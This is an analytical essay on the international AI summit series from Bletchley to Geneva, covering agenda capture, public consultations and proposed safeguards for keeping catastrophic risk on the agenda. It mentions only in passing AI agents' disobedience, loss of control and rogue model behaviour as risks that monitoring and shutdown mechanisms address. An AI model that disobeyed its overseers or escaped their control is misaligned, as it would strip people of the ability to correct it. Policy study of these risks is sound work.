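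The International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), followed the same path from a short list to a general duty. By the 1980s governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS appeared in China in 2002, it was on nobody's list. The WHO's members rewrote the rules in 2005 to cover any event, whatever its cause, that might become an international emergency. Officials ask four questions:

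- Could the effect on public health be serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

The new rules combine general questions with a short list of diseases that a government must always report, even from a single case: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus and any new type of human influenza. The questions allow the rules to cover a disease that nobody has thought of, and the list prevents an official from arguing that a disease everybody already fears doesn't need to be reported. The negotiators gave up very little by including both, because adding a few names to a document doesn't take hospital beds away from other patients.

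### Britain's plan for influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." Early in 2020, Jenny Harries, England's deputy chief medical officer, had called the country an "international exemplar" of preparedness, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, examined the period from June 2009 to January 2020, using more than 200 witness statements and evidence from 68 witnesses at public hearings, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024). She found that governments had long planned for influenza, but that their plans were inadequate for Covid-19. The National (2024) reports her conclusion that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", since SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already caused outbreaks abroad.

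Britain's 2017 risk register still listed a new infectious disease alongside influenza, but officials assumed that the new disease could kill up to 100 people and influenza up to 750,000, so planners worked on influenza. They could expect some help from existing antiviral drugs and a type of vaccine that manufacturers already knew how to make. Covid-19 had neither at first, so countries needed mass testing and contact tracing. South Korea had built up both after a MERS outbreak in 2015.

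This partly supports all-hazards planning, because planning for one catastrophe means guessing what form it will take. People who work on AI risk could make the same error by preparing thoroughly for, say, a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, and then facing a kind of failure they never tested for.

But South Korea's advantage also came from preparing for a specific kind of disease. Hallett found that Britain lacked general capacity as well. High levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made people more vulnerable, and health and social care were running close to or beyond their limits in normal times, so even a perfect coronavirus plan would have sent patients to full hospitals.

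Hallett recommended a new strategy for pandemics, with a nationwide exercise at least every three years. An exercise can reveal the problem in the risk register if its organisers choose a disease the plan wasn't written for. If they rehearse influenza again, they will mostly learn how well the country can carry out the old plan.

### When general capacity is enough

General emergency capacity protects people from an extreme event when the event mainly requires more of what ordinary emergencies require, and when someone has planned and practised for that scale. Much of the response to AI-assisted disasters is of this kind. An emergency doctor doesn't need to know whether someone used AI to help design the virus, and a generator works the same way after a cyberattack as after a storm. People worried about catastrophic AI risk lose little by sharing these capacities with everyone else.

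Prevention, however, is specific to the hazard, as it was for terrorism. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, watching AI agents for signs of disobedience and building a shutdown mechanism do nothing for flood victims. If this work has to compete with ambulances for money, it starts at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with its value.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Better ambulances would save five lives a year. A monitoring programme would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That would save 500 lives a year on average, a hundred times as many as the ambulances. But even without monitoring, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe would happen in the next ten years. After ten years, reviewers would probably credit the ambulances with saving 50 lives and the monitoring with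 saving none.

The ambulances are sometimes the better choice. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is only 1 in a million, monitoring saves one life every two years on average, and the ambulances save ten times as many. At 1 in 100,000, the two programmes are equally good. Nobody can say with confidence whether the risk from AI is above or below that level, so the example can't show how much a government should spend on prevention, but it does show that a record of past use is a poor way to decide.

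Willis and colleagues advise governments facing this kind of uncertainty to look for a mix of measures that would do reasonably well in many possible futures, rather than the best plan for one. They would rely as far as possible on measures that help against several risks, and add specialised ones where no general measure is enough. Here that would mean buying some ambulances and some monitoring, and keeping the monitoring even after ten quiet years.

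## Telling capture apart from legitimate reprioritization

People who want catastrophic risk at the top of the agenda often describe its decline in priority since 2023 as capture. Some of their critics say that AI companies and wealthy donors had already captured the agenda at Bletchley, and that the later summits gave other people a chance to shape it. A fair test for capture must be able to show that either side is wrong.

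### The charge against Bletchley

Two days before the Bletchley summit, unions and civil society groups published an open letter to Rishi Sunak with more than 100 signatories, including Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), they called the summit a "closed door event" and complained that it focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their own examples were people who lose a job because of an algorithm or a loan because of their postcode, and police forces that rely on discredited predictions of crime. They thought that tackling these problems would also lay the foundations for managing later risks.

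The complaint about the guest list was largely fair for a meeting of 100 people, but some critics did attend. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, one of the signatories, was there both days. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, warned government leaders and company executives that a few firms were entrenching their dominance over the economy. Outside the summit, a parallel series of events called the AI Fringe was meant to include communities that had rarely taken part in discussions of AI safety.

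Journalists concentrated on money. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, investigated people connected with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Matt Clifford, Sunak's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) added that several members had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose funders have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. One of these funders, Open Philanthropy, had given $2.4 million to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute, and Google had given it $10 million since 2016.

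These links show that companies and donors had access, but not what they did with it. The two donors to Mila also wanted different things, since Google sells AI and Open Philanthropy funds people who warn about it. But Byline Times argued that talk of future disaster also suits the big companies, because it draws attention away from their present conduct and helps shut out new competitors.

David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI and a very different kind of critic, later made the same accusation when he attacked effective altruism's influence on the debate in 2025. Open Philanthropy replied in a statement to Fortune (2025) that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that worry leaders across the political spectrum. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder criticism. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks the movements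 most concerned with them get outsized resources because their ideas fit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, objects to the concept of AI safety as well as its funding. An AI system might reject a woman's job application for reasons connected with her sex, even though the software has no bug and nobody has hacked it. If the system gives no reasons, she can't prove that she has a complaint. A government could still call the system safe, because the safety policies of 2023 required developers to share test results with officials but did not require systems to explain their decisions to the people affected. Deepak P fears that the "safe" label would protect the system from criticism.

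Governments in poorer countries complained less about being harmed by AI than about not having it. Nicolás Grossman, who directs an index of responsible AI, told New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that countries in the Global South need AI for urgent development problems while also competing with far richer powers and trying to limit inequality at home. More than 80% of the world's people live in these countries, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight governments had little authority to decide on their behalf that frontier risk came first. But we can't tell from population figures what those people would choose, and the 2026 meeting in Barbados asked for both computing power and control of frontier models.

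### The safety side's reply

Sunak conceded before the summit that existential risk was not something to lose sleep over yet. According to Computer Weekly, he said the summit dealt with it because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did materialise. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends similar reasoning against the editors of the journal Nature, who had asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title refers to the principle that the bigger a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good argument for putting catastrophic risk on the agenda, but it doesn't show how much of the agenda that risk should take up, and it also supports including other unlikely disasters.

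Safety advocates can also point out that the other concerns were already being worked on elsewhere. Deepak P lists four academic conferences on fairness, ethics and social good that began between 2018 and 2021, and the EU had been working on its AI Act since well before the summit. But an academic conference would be little help to a worker in Britain who had just been dismissed by an algorithm.

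### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and they think people diagnose it much too readily. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission that supervised railroads, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted this ever since as evidence that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney expected. Similarly, the links that The Citizens found make influence plausible but don't show that anyone used it.

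Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims capture. They wrote about industries and regulators, but accept that other interests can capture a regulation too, so their standard is easy to adapt to a coalition:

1. State what the shared interest was, clearly enough that somebody could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that the coalition's agenda moved away from that interest and towards one member's own.
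3. Show that this member meant to bring about the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet fairly. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. A coalition's closest equivalent is its founding text. It is better to treat that text as a starting assumption than as the definition of the shared interest, because a definition would make every departure look like capture, including corrections of the founders' mistakes. Newcomers can overturn the assumption by showing, for example, that the founders shut out people with a large stake in the decision or badly misjudged a risk.

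The third requirement matters because every policy benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that anyone looking for winners is "virtually certain" to find them. Carpenter and Moss also require a repeated pattern, so a single summit declaration is not enough. The Paris and New Delhi declarations both neglected severe risks, but different governments led the drafting.

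By this standard, the case against Bletchley is incomplete. The heads of three AI companies lobbied Sunak the month before he announced the summit, which partly meets the third requirement. But Bletchley had no earlier summit agenda to depart from. A critic would need another baseline, such as British AI policy before 2023, and would have to show that work on discrimination or workers' rights shrank after the lobbying.

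Deepak P attempts a comparison of this kind for the EU's AI Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, whereas in December 2023 the European Parliament announced a deal to ensure that AI itself "is safe". The evidence is weak because the comparison is between a draft law and a press release, and the same sentence of the press release promises respect for fundamental rights.

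Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, it would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. A safety group that thinks a summit has been weakly captured therefore has a reason to stay and press for better wording. If it thinks the summit now gives governments an excuse to do nothing about severe risks, it should probably put its effort elsewhere.

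### Five things to check

Intent is hard to observe, but most changes of priority leave other traces:

- whether the people who made the change cited new evidence
- who held the pen
- whether those affected had a hearing before the decision
- whether the result matched what they asked for
- whether the displaced issue kept another venue.

New evidence justifies giving a concern lower priority only if it bears on that concern. Public First's *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit* argues that AI's benefits had become clearer since Bletchley, and cites polls in which more people used tools such as ChatGPT and many workers were satisfied with them. This is a good reason to talk more about adoption, but it is very little evidence about whether a future model could help somebody make a weapon. The International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the Paris summit, did address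 that question.

It is suspicious when the person who drafts a change in priorities also gains from it and nobody else could propose an alternative. Drafting alone doesn't prove capture, because somebody has to write the text.

A hearing can be a formality. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* reports that fewer than one in three people expect their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, so the fourth check matters more than the third. Both checks put catastrophic risk at a disadvantage, however, because the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened can't organise the way workers who have lost their jobs to an algorithm can. Someone else has to speak for them, and that person's right to do so can always be challenged.

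The fifth check is whether work on a dropped topic continues elsewhere, which separates a division of labour from suppression. If a summit drops a topic but specialists continue the work with funding and access to governments, the loss is limited. But a drafter could offer critics a separate forum to keep them quiet, so it matters whether anyone with power attends.

### The consultation before the Paris summit

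Paris is a good case for trying out the checks because France's partners ran a large consultation in the autumn of 2024. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) records that 11,661 people took part online between 16 September and 4 November, submitting 575 proposals and casting 121,325 votes. The Future Society ran a separate consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations.

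The organisers grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas, which had clear majorities in favour, and 9 controversial ones. The popular idea with the most proposals, 34, was to monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control. The next, with 27, was to limit AI to certain uses. Some supporters of the first idea wanted to prevent "potential loss of control", and one slogan was "control AI before it controls us". Others were thinking of teachers and friendships, so the figure of 34 doesn't measure support for the Bletchley agenda, but it is evidence against the view that only specialists and companies cared about control.

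By contrast, participants disagreed about making AI free for everyone and about using it to solve global problems such as food shortages. Both ideas are close to the themes France favoured. Another popular idea, with 20 proposals, was global governance, including regular reports on AI like those on climate change. Governments had already commissioned a similar report at Bletchley.

The Future Society combined the results of both consultations into five priority areas, each with specific requests. The table compares the main requests with the summit's outcomes.

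| Request | Outcome in Paris |
|---|---|
| Clear thresholds for oversight | None |
| Report card on companies' commitments | None from the summit |
| International scientific cooperation on AI risks | Presentation of the existing scientific report |
| Global education initiative | Not among the main outcomes |
| Task force on disruption to jobs | Network of observatories on jobs |
| Mandatory energy-efficiency standards | Observatory on energy use |
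| AI for healthcare, climate and other public purposes | New platform for public interest AI |

On this reading, the summit met one of the seven requests, met three in a weaker form and left out three. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists the platform, Current AI, among the summit's practical results. Most of the requests left out would have let outsiders hold companies to account. Renaissance Numérique (2025) identifies risk thresholds, companies' accountability for their promises and the inclusion of civil society as key concerns of the same consultation. Two of these would have served people worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination equally well.

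The consultation's timing makes it hard to use as a justification for the summit's priorities. It opened in September 2024, two months after outside observers had described France's new agenda, and its results went to working groups that already existed. France may have guessed correctly what people wanted on jobs and energy, but it can't have learned this from the consultation.

The consultation also has weaknesses. Participants chose to take part, and asking about "the public good" makes some answers more likely than others. The organisers compared participants with French population statistics, which suggests that most lived in France and could not represent the Global South. The Future Society works on AI governance and wants stronger oversight, so its choice of experts and its summary may favour that position.

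Other accounts of how Paris treated outsiders are mixed. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities*, Komaitis (2025) thought organisers needed to redesign how they involve stakeholders. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found that attendees agreed the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, although nobody could be sure these would win. AlgorithmWatch might have welcomed a turn towards present harms, but it asked in the title of *AI Action Summit in Paris* whether the summit was a missed opportunity. The group had wanted a challenge to large companies' belief that bigger models are better.

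### Public concern and negotiating time

Part of the case against Bletchley is the psychological claim that warnings of extinction distract people from harm that is already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first and third studies rated what AI could cause. Those in the second and third rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

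People who read about existential risks became more inclined to think AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second study, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such effect in the third and largest study, where every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

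*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in an interview with the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. The cautious version is better because participants read five short items in an online survey, whereas newspapers and politicians can repeat a message for years.

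The result may also not carry over to diplomacy because the main questions let people rate every risk highly, while negotiators have to choose. Suppose an official rates bias at 7 out of 10 and loss of control at 6. After reading some warnings, the official still rates bias at 7 but now rates loss of control at 8. In Hoes and Gilardi's terms, there has been no distraction. But if the official's delegation can insist on only one change to a declaration, it will now ask for wording on loss of control instead of wording on bias.

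The same thing can happen in the other direction. A host who wants the summit to discuss jobs only has to persuade people that jobs are slightly more pressing this year, not that catastrophic risk is less serious. The effects in the experiments were small, so they would change the decision only when the two concerns were already close in priority.

Some requests don't force a coalition to choose between risks. A public report card on companies' promises can cover both biased hiring and biological weapons, and it takes up little more space in a declaration than one that covers only biological weapons. Thresholds for severe risk are different because someone has to negotiate each one.

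A broad campaign may even attract more public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A safety group that shares a platform with people who work on those subjects might therefore gain supporters, but it would still have to compete with its new partners for space in the joint text.

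### Four cases

The table applies the standard and the five checks to four cases from earlier sections. The concern that lost ground differs from case to case, and in the EU case it was not a catastrophic risk.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | EU code, 2025 | Garland Fund, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that lost ground | Severe AI risks | Severe AI risks | Discrimination | Mob violence |
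| Record of the shared interest | Bletchley and Seoul texts | Bletchley and Seoul texts | AI Act | NAACP board minutes |
| Shift away from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beneficiary caused the shift | Plausible | Unknown | Strong evidence, no proof | Disputed |
| New evidence cited | On benefits, not on severe risks | Unknown | No, a legal argument | Yes, on school spending |
| Who held the pen | France, with India as co-chair | India | Independent chairs | The Fund's committee |
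| Those affected heard first | Too late to affect the themes | In part | Yes, with unequal access | NAACP leaders; others unknown |
| Result matched their requests | In part | On access, not on rights | Mostly not | Disputed |
| Another venue | Yes | Yes | Other EU laws | Yes, with fewer resources |

All four cases show a shift, so a shift alone is poor evidence of capture. The cases differ most in what is known about the cause.

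New Delhi is the hardest to judge. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, but Hickok and colleagues report that civil society was not admitted on the day of the prime minister's speech, and write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Many people welcomed the declaration's promises on access to AI, but the declaration did not address human rights or set up a way to track whether governments kept their word.

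Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report accusations of corporate capture in New Delhi, and note that groups working on AI ethics and on AI safety had both moved to events outside the main programme. If so, it would be wrong to say that either camp took the agenda from the other. But the accusation that companies took it has the same problem as the one against Bletchley. Although chief executives had the best places on stage, nobody has shown that they changed the declaration's wording.

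The EU code comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Google and Microsoft asked in writing for discrimination to be removed from the mandatory list and benefited when it was. Evidence that the chairs had decided on the change before the companies asked would remove most of the case for capture.

The Garland Fund case shows a limit of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because they look for a beneficiary and there was no obvious one. The Fund's directors made no money from lawsuits over schools, and the families who stood to gain were the people the NAACP existed to serve. By their definition there may have been no capture, even if Walter White drafted the plan against his own judgement because the NAACP needed the grant. Anyone who asked only who gained would miss a donor who overrides an organisation for its own good. In this case, the letters about who would write what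 are more revealing.

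## Safeguards that keep catastrophic risk on a broad agenda

Safety had one of the five tracks at the Paris summit, but the safety panels were dropped from the official programme at the last minute, according to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025). A host that controls the programme can evidently keep a subject on the agenda in name while removing most of its content. Better safeguards take some of those decisions away from the host, or at least make them visible.

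The table ranks ten safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they work. Nobody has tested any of them properly, and the order of the last five is close to guesswork.

| | Safeguard | What it guards against | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific report with its own mandate | Governments' control of the text | International AI Safety Report, UN panel |
| 2 | Legal duty to assess named risks | Quiet omission | EU AI Act, US law of 2022 |
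| 3 | Earmarked budget | Loss of money and staff | US terrorism and biodefence programmes |
| 4 | Public tracking of promises | Forgotten commitments | Companies' Seoul pledges |
| 5 | Shared drafting or amendment rights | Control by a single drafter | Seoul summit |
| 6 | Separate track for advanced AI | Dilution as members join | Bletchley and Seoul, in part |
| 7 | Right to dissent or leave | Pressure to accept a weak text | Paris summit, Partnership on AI |
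| 8 | Agreed minimum terms | Erosion from one text to the next | Disease list in the health regulations |
| 9 | Permanent secretariat | Lost memory between hosts | Other international bodies |
| 10 | Standing agenda item | Removal of the subject | Paris and New Delhi, with little success |

### Reports, laws and money

The scientific report ranks first because it has kept covering loss of control through several changes of host, including years when the summit declarations left the subject out. Governments don't have to agree on its contents, but they can also ignore it. Knott notes in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the Paris statement never mentions the report, although governments had commissioned it at Bletchley. Future hosts could agree to publish a formal reply to each edition, so that a host that rejected the findings would have to do so in writing.

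A legal duty can outlast the politicians who wanted it, because their successors must repeal the law or break it, but its strength depends on its definitions and deadlines. Because of the EU's AI Act, the code of practice kept some list of systemic risks, but the chairs made discrimination optional even though it had a similar basis in the Act. The American law of 2022 set a deadline for assessing catastrophic risks but none for adding the emergency annex.

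Summits can agree on standards for parliaments to adopt, though they can't pass laws themselves. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, wants the Geneva summit to lay an international basis for handling extreme AI risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and systemically important banks. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) reports that members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion for a more ambitious summit with enough funding, and that the government recommends accepting it. Such a basis might resemble the banking rules negotiated in Basel, which bind banks only once a country writes them into its own law.

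Earmarked money protected terrorism preparedness in the United States after 2001, even though official policy covered all hazards. Earmarking would have protected a mistaken priority equally well. An earmark can also be dropped before the budget is approved. The Garland Fund's committee proposed $10,000 for the campaign against lynching, but the item was gone by the time the directors voted.

The Geneva summit depends partly on outside money. Around the end of 2025, partners including companies, cantons, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million francs towards a budget then estimated at about 5 million, according to the Swiss ministry papers *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK and EDA, 2026). The government's rule that sponsors may not influence the agenda should stop a company from paying to remove a session on severe risks. The organisers could still leave too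 little money for such a session, which earmarking funds for it would prevent.

### Tracking, drafting and leaving

The evidence for public tracking comes from two promises made at Seoul, one by companies to publish safety frameworks and one by ministers to set thresholds. A watchdog graded the companies by name, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Nobody graded the ministers, and their thresholds never appeared. The companies may have had other reasons to publish, such as the EU's rules, so the comparison only suggests that tracking helps.

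The Partnership on AI, which plans a tracker of its own, was also due to start regular calls in spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a consultation with a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, found frustration with summits that produce principles without carrying them out, and recommended a "credible follow-up mechanism". But its main themes were open infrastructure and the effects of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights, rather than loss of control over frontier models, and a tracker can only monitor commitments that have been made.

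The effectiveness of shared drafting as a safeguard seems to depend on who the second drafter is. The wording on severe risk survived at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-chaired, but disappeared at the Paris summit, which India co-chaired.

Dissent has a poor record of changing texts. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, and Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, without any visible concession. Leaving also weakens a forum that may be useful later. An international governance expert told Transformer that the most important thing was for the summits to continue, because governments would be grateful for them if something went badly wrong. Joining a second, narrower agreement is often better than leaving. Several governments did this when they signed the Paris Call after endorsing the New Delhi Declaration.

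Minimum terms would change the outcome of the drafting model described earlier. In that model, the pivotal member wanted a text that scored 50, the drafter wanted 10 and the founding text scored 80, so the drafter could propose 20 and still have it accepted. If the members had agreed beforehand that no draft may score below 40, the drafter would propose 40, which the pivotal member would clearly prefer to the founding text. A strong founding text didn't help because it only determined what happened after a refusal, whereas a floor limits what the drafter may offer. The health regulations set a similar minimum by listing four diseases that governments must always report. The Bletchley founders set no floor, and a future host would have to consent to one now.

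A permanent secretariat could track unfulfilled promises and write the first draft of a declaration. Writing the first draft would give it control over the text, so somebody would try to capture that role. Velasco and colleagues warn that whoever hosts a secretariat may influence it, and that China is not a member of the OECD, one obvious host.

### The two-track model

The most detailed plan for the summits combines several of these safeguards. Velasco and colleagues published it through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Nicolas Miailhe and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on Bletchley, as well as researchers from Chinese institutes and two Google DeepMind employees. They don't all agree with every recommendation.

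| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | AI in the public interest |
| Governments | A core group that meets agreed criteria | A wider group invited by the host or proposed by the Track 1 committee |
| Who sets the agenda | A committee of Track 1 members | The host |
| Main product | Political declarations and agreements | Discussion and other initiatives |

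"Advanced AI" means systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day. The criteria for Track 1 could include a country's AI capabilities, its concentration of experts, its regulations and whether leading developers fall under its jurisdiction. Members would review these criteria periodically. The memo names 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers.

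Track 1 members would choose each host two years ahead from competing bids, with the role rotating between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" to plan together, much as three successive EU presidencies share an 18-month programme. A small permanent staff would work on every summit, and each host would add its own people. Ministers and technical experts would meet once between annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

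The plan has a gap because hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". Even if the Track 1 committee had put severe risk on the Paris agenda, France could have left it out of the results.

The troika would also carry forward only what recent hosts cared about, which by now is mostly a broad agenda. For Paris it would have consisted of South Korea, France and India, and for Geneva it would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Preserving the original subject would therefore depend mostly on the multi-year roadmap that Velasco and colleagues propose.

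### What governments have adopted

In *One Year Later*, an update dated 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues find that the series still relies on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They again argue for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and extra technical meetings.

Governments have made more progress on choosing future summit hosts. By February 2026 they had announced hosts through 2028, giving the United Arab Emirates roughly the two years' notice that the memo recommends. The UAE will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). UVEK and EDA describe an informal troika that had emerged by mid-2025, but no formal process for choosing hosts. Around the end of that year, Switzerland was still waiting for India to confirm it officially as the next host. The sitting host apparently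 had a large say in who came next, whereas under the memo's proposal a committee would decide.

Switzerland is not among the 16 possible members of Track 1. Under the 2025 plan, it could not have bid for the summit, even though the plan gives preference to neutral venues.

### Objections and replies

A small track would exclude 156 of the UN's 193 member states, including every country in Africa and Latin America. Kenya would be left out even though it belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes. Critics can object that such a track excludes most of humanity, although its 16 members include China and India and together have nearly half the world's people.

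Lucia Velasco and colleagues reply that small groups reach agreement more easily, that Track 2 would hear other countries, and that larger bodies such as the UN already deal with broader AI questions. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) also expects solutions from "smaller expert or regional gatherings". Velasco told Transformer that it would make no sense to discuss signs of rogue behaviour in the latest model with every country, and asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has no comparable technology.

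This is a good argument for keeping some technical information within a small group, but a weaker one for letting that group decide alone how much risk is acceptable, since an engineered pandemic would also reach countries without an AI industry. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes instead that the UN's universal Dialogue produce a framework for evaluating frontier AI over its first two meetings. That would be fairer, but catastrophic risk barely appeared among the main themes of the first meeting.

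The two-track model may also entrench the states and companies that are already ahead. Track 1 members would choose the hosts and could propose guests for Track 2, though they need neither power to discuss dangerous AI models. The memo acknowledges that a few powerful nations could dominate a fixed membership, and proposes periodic reviews of the criteria in response. It also argues that companies have to be included because they build the systems. Governments could meet much of this objection by giving Track 1 control over only its own agenda.

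The hardest objection to answer is that Track 1 needs the United States and China to take part. Velasco's point about national security explains why a superpower would prefer a small meeting to a large one, but not why it would attend either. Neutral venues may help a little. China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but one participant reported that "Chinese participation was almost none" (*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*). Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call nine months later.

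If larger powers stay away, medium-sized countries could go ahead without them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a proposal for these countries to act together, possibly under Canadian leadership. It also notes that the United States can halt a model's release on its own, as it had just done with Anthropic. A middle-power coalition has no such control over American developers, though its members could restrict access to their own markets.

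### How the Seoul thresholds could have survived Paris

At Seoul, ministers promised work on thresholds, and part of that work is measurement. Suppose novices complete 30% of a difficult laboratory procedure unaided and 70% with a model's help. Scientists can establish those figures, but governments have to decide whether 70% is too high.

The ministers didn't assign the work to anyone, so the most useful safeguard would have been to name an author and set a deadline. They could have asked the British and American institutes to publish draft thresholds by December 2024. This would not have lost any signatures, because governments don't have to agree to a draft before it is published. The scientific report was a less suitable place for the thresholds, because its experts avoid policy recommendations and governments might have stopped supporting it if they had started making them.

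Agreement would have been harder. If each member has a 98% chance of accepting a clause, as in the earlier illustration, the clause has a 72% chance of passing among the 16 possible Track 1 members and a 30% chance among the 60 signatories of the Paris statement, counting the EU and the African Union Commission. But China had not signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, and the new American administration disliked the subject. If China and the United States were in both groups and each had a 50% chance of accepting, the chances of passing would fall to 19% and 8%. A small track helps, but not much if it needs the consent of the two most reluctant members.

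An optional annex to the Paris statement would have avoided this problem. The 58 states could still have signed the main text, and any government that wanted thresholds could have signed the annex too. All the possible Track 1 members except China had made the promise on thresholds at Seoul. Without the United States, at most 14 of them could have signed the annex, perhaps including Britain, which complained that the Paris text did too little on national security. The annex would then have lacked the United States and China, the only two countries capable of developing frontier models, according to Transformer.

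Restricting the annex to Track 1 would also have made it less legitimate. Of the 27 countries that signed at Seoul, 13 are not in Track 1, including Chile, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda, and they would have had no say in carrying out their own commitment. There was little reason to exclude them, since an optional annex doesn't need unanimity. Opening it to all the Seoul signatories would have raised the maximum number of participants, again without the United States, to 26 countries and the EU.

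France could have refused to attach the annex. Supporters of the annex could then have published it separately during the summit, where Britain signed two other agreements, but fewer heads of government would have noticed it.

A weaker rule would have been even easier to follow. Each summit statement could list the promises that had fallen due since the last one and report the results. France would only have had to add a sentence saying that ministers had produced no thresholds, without supporting thresholds itself or persuading anyone else to.
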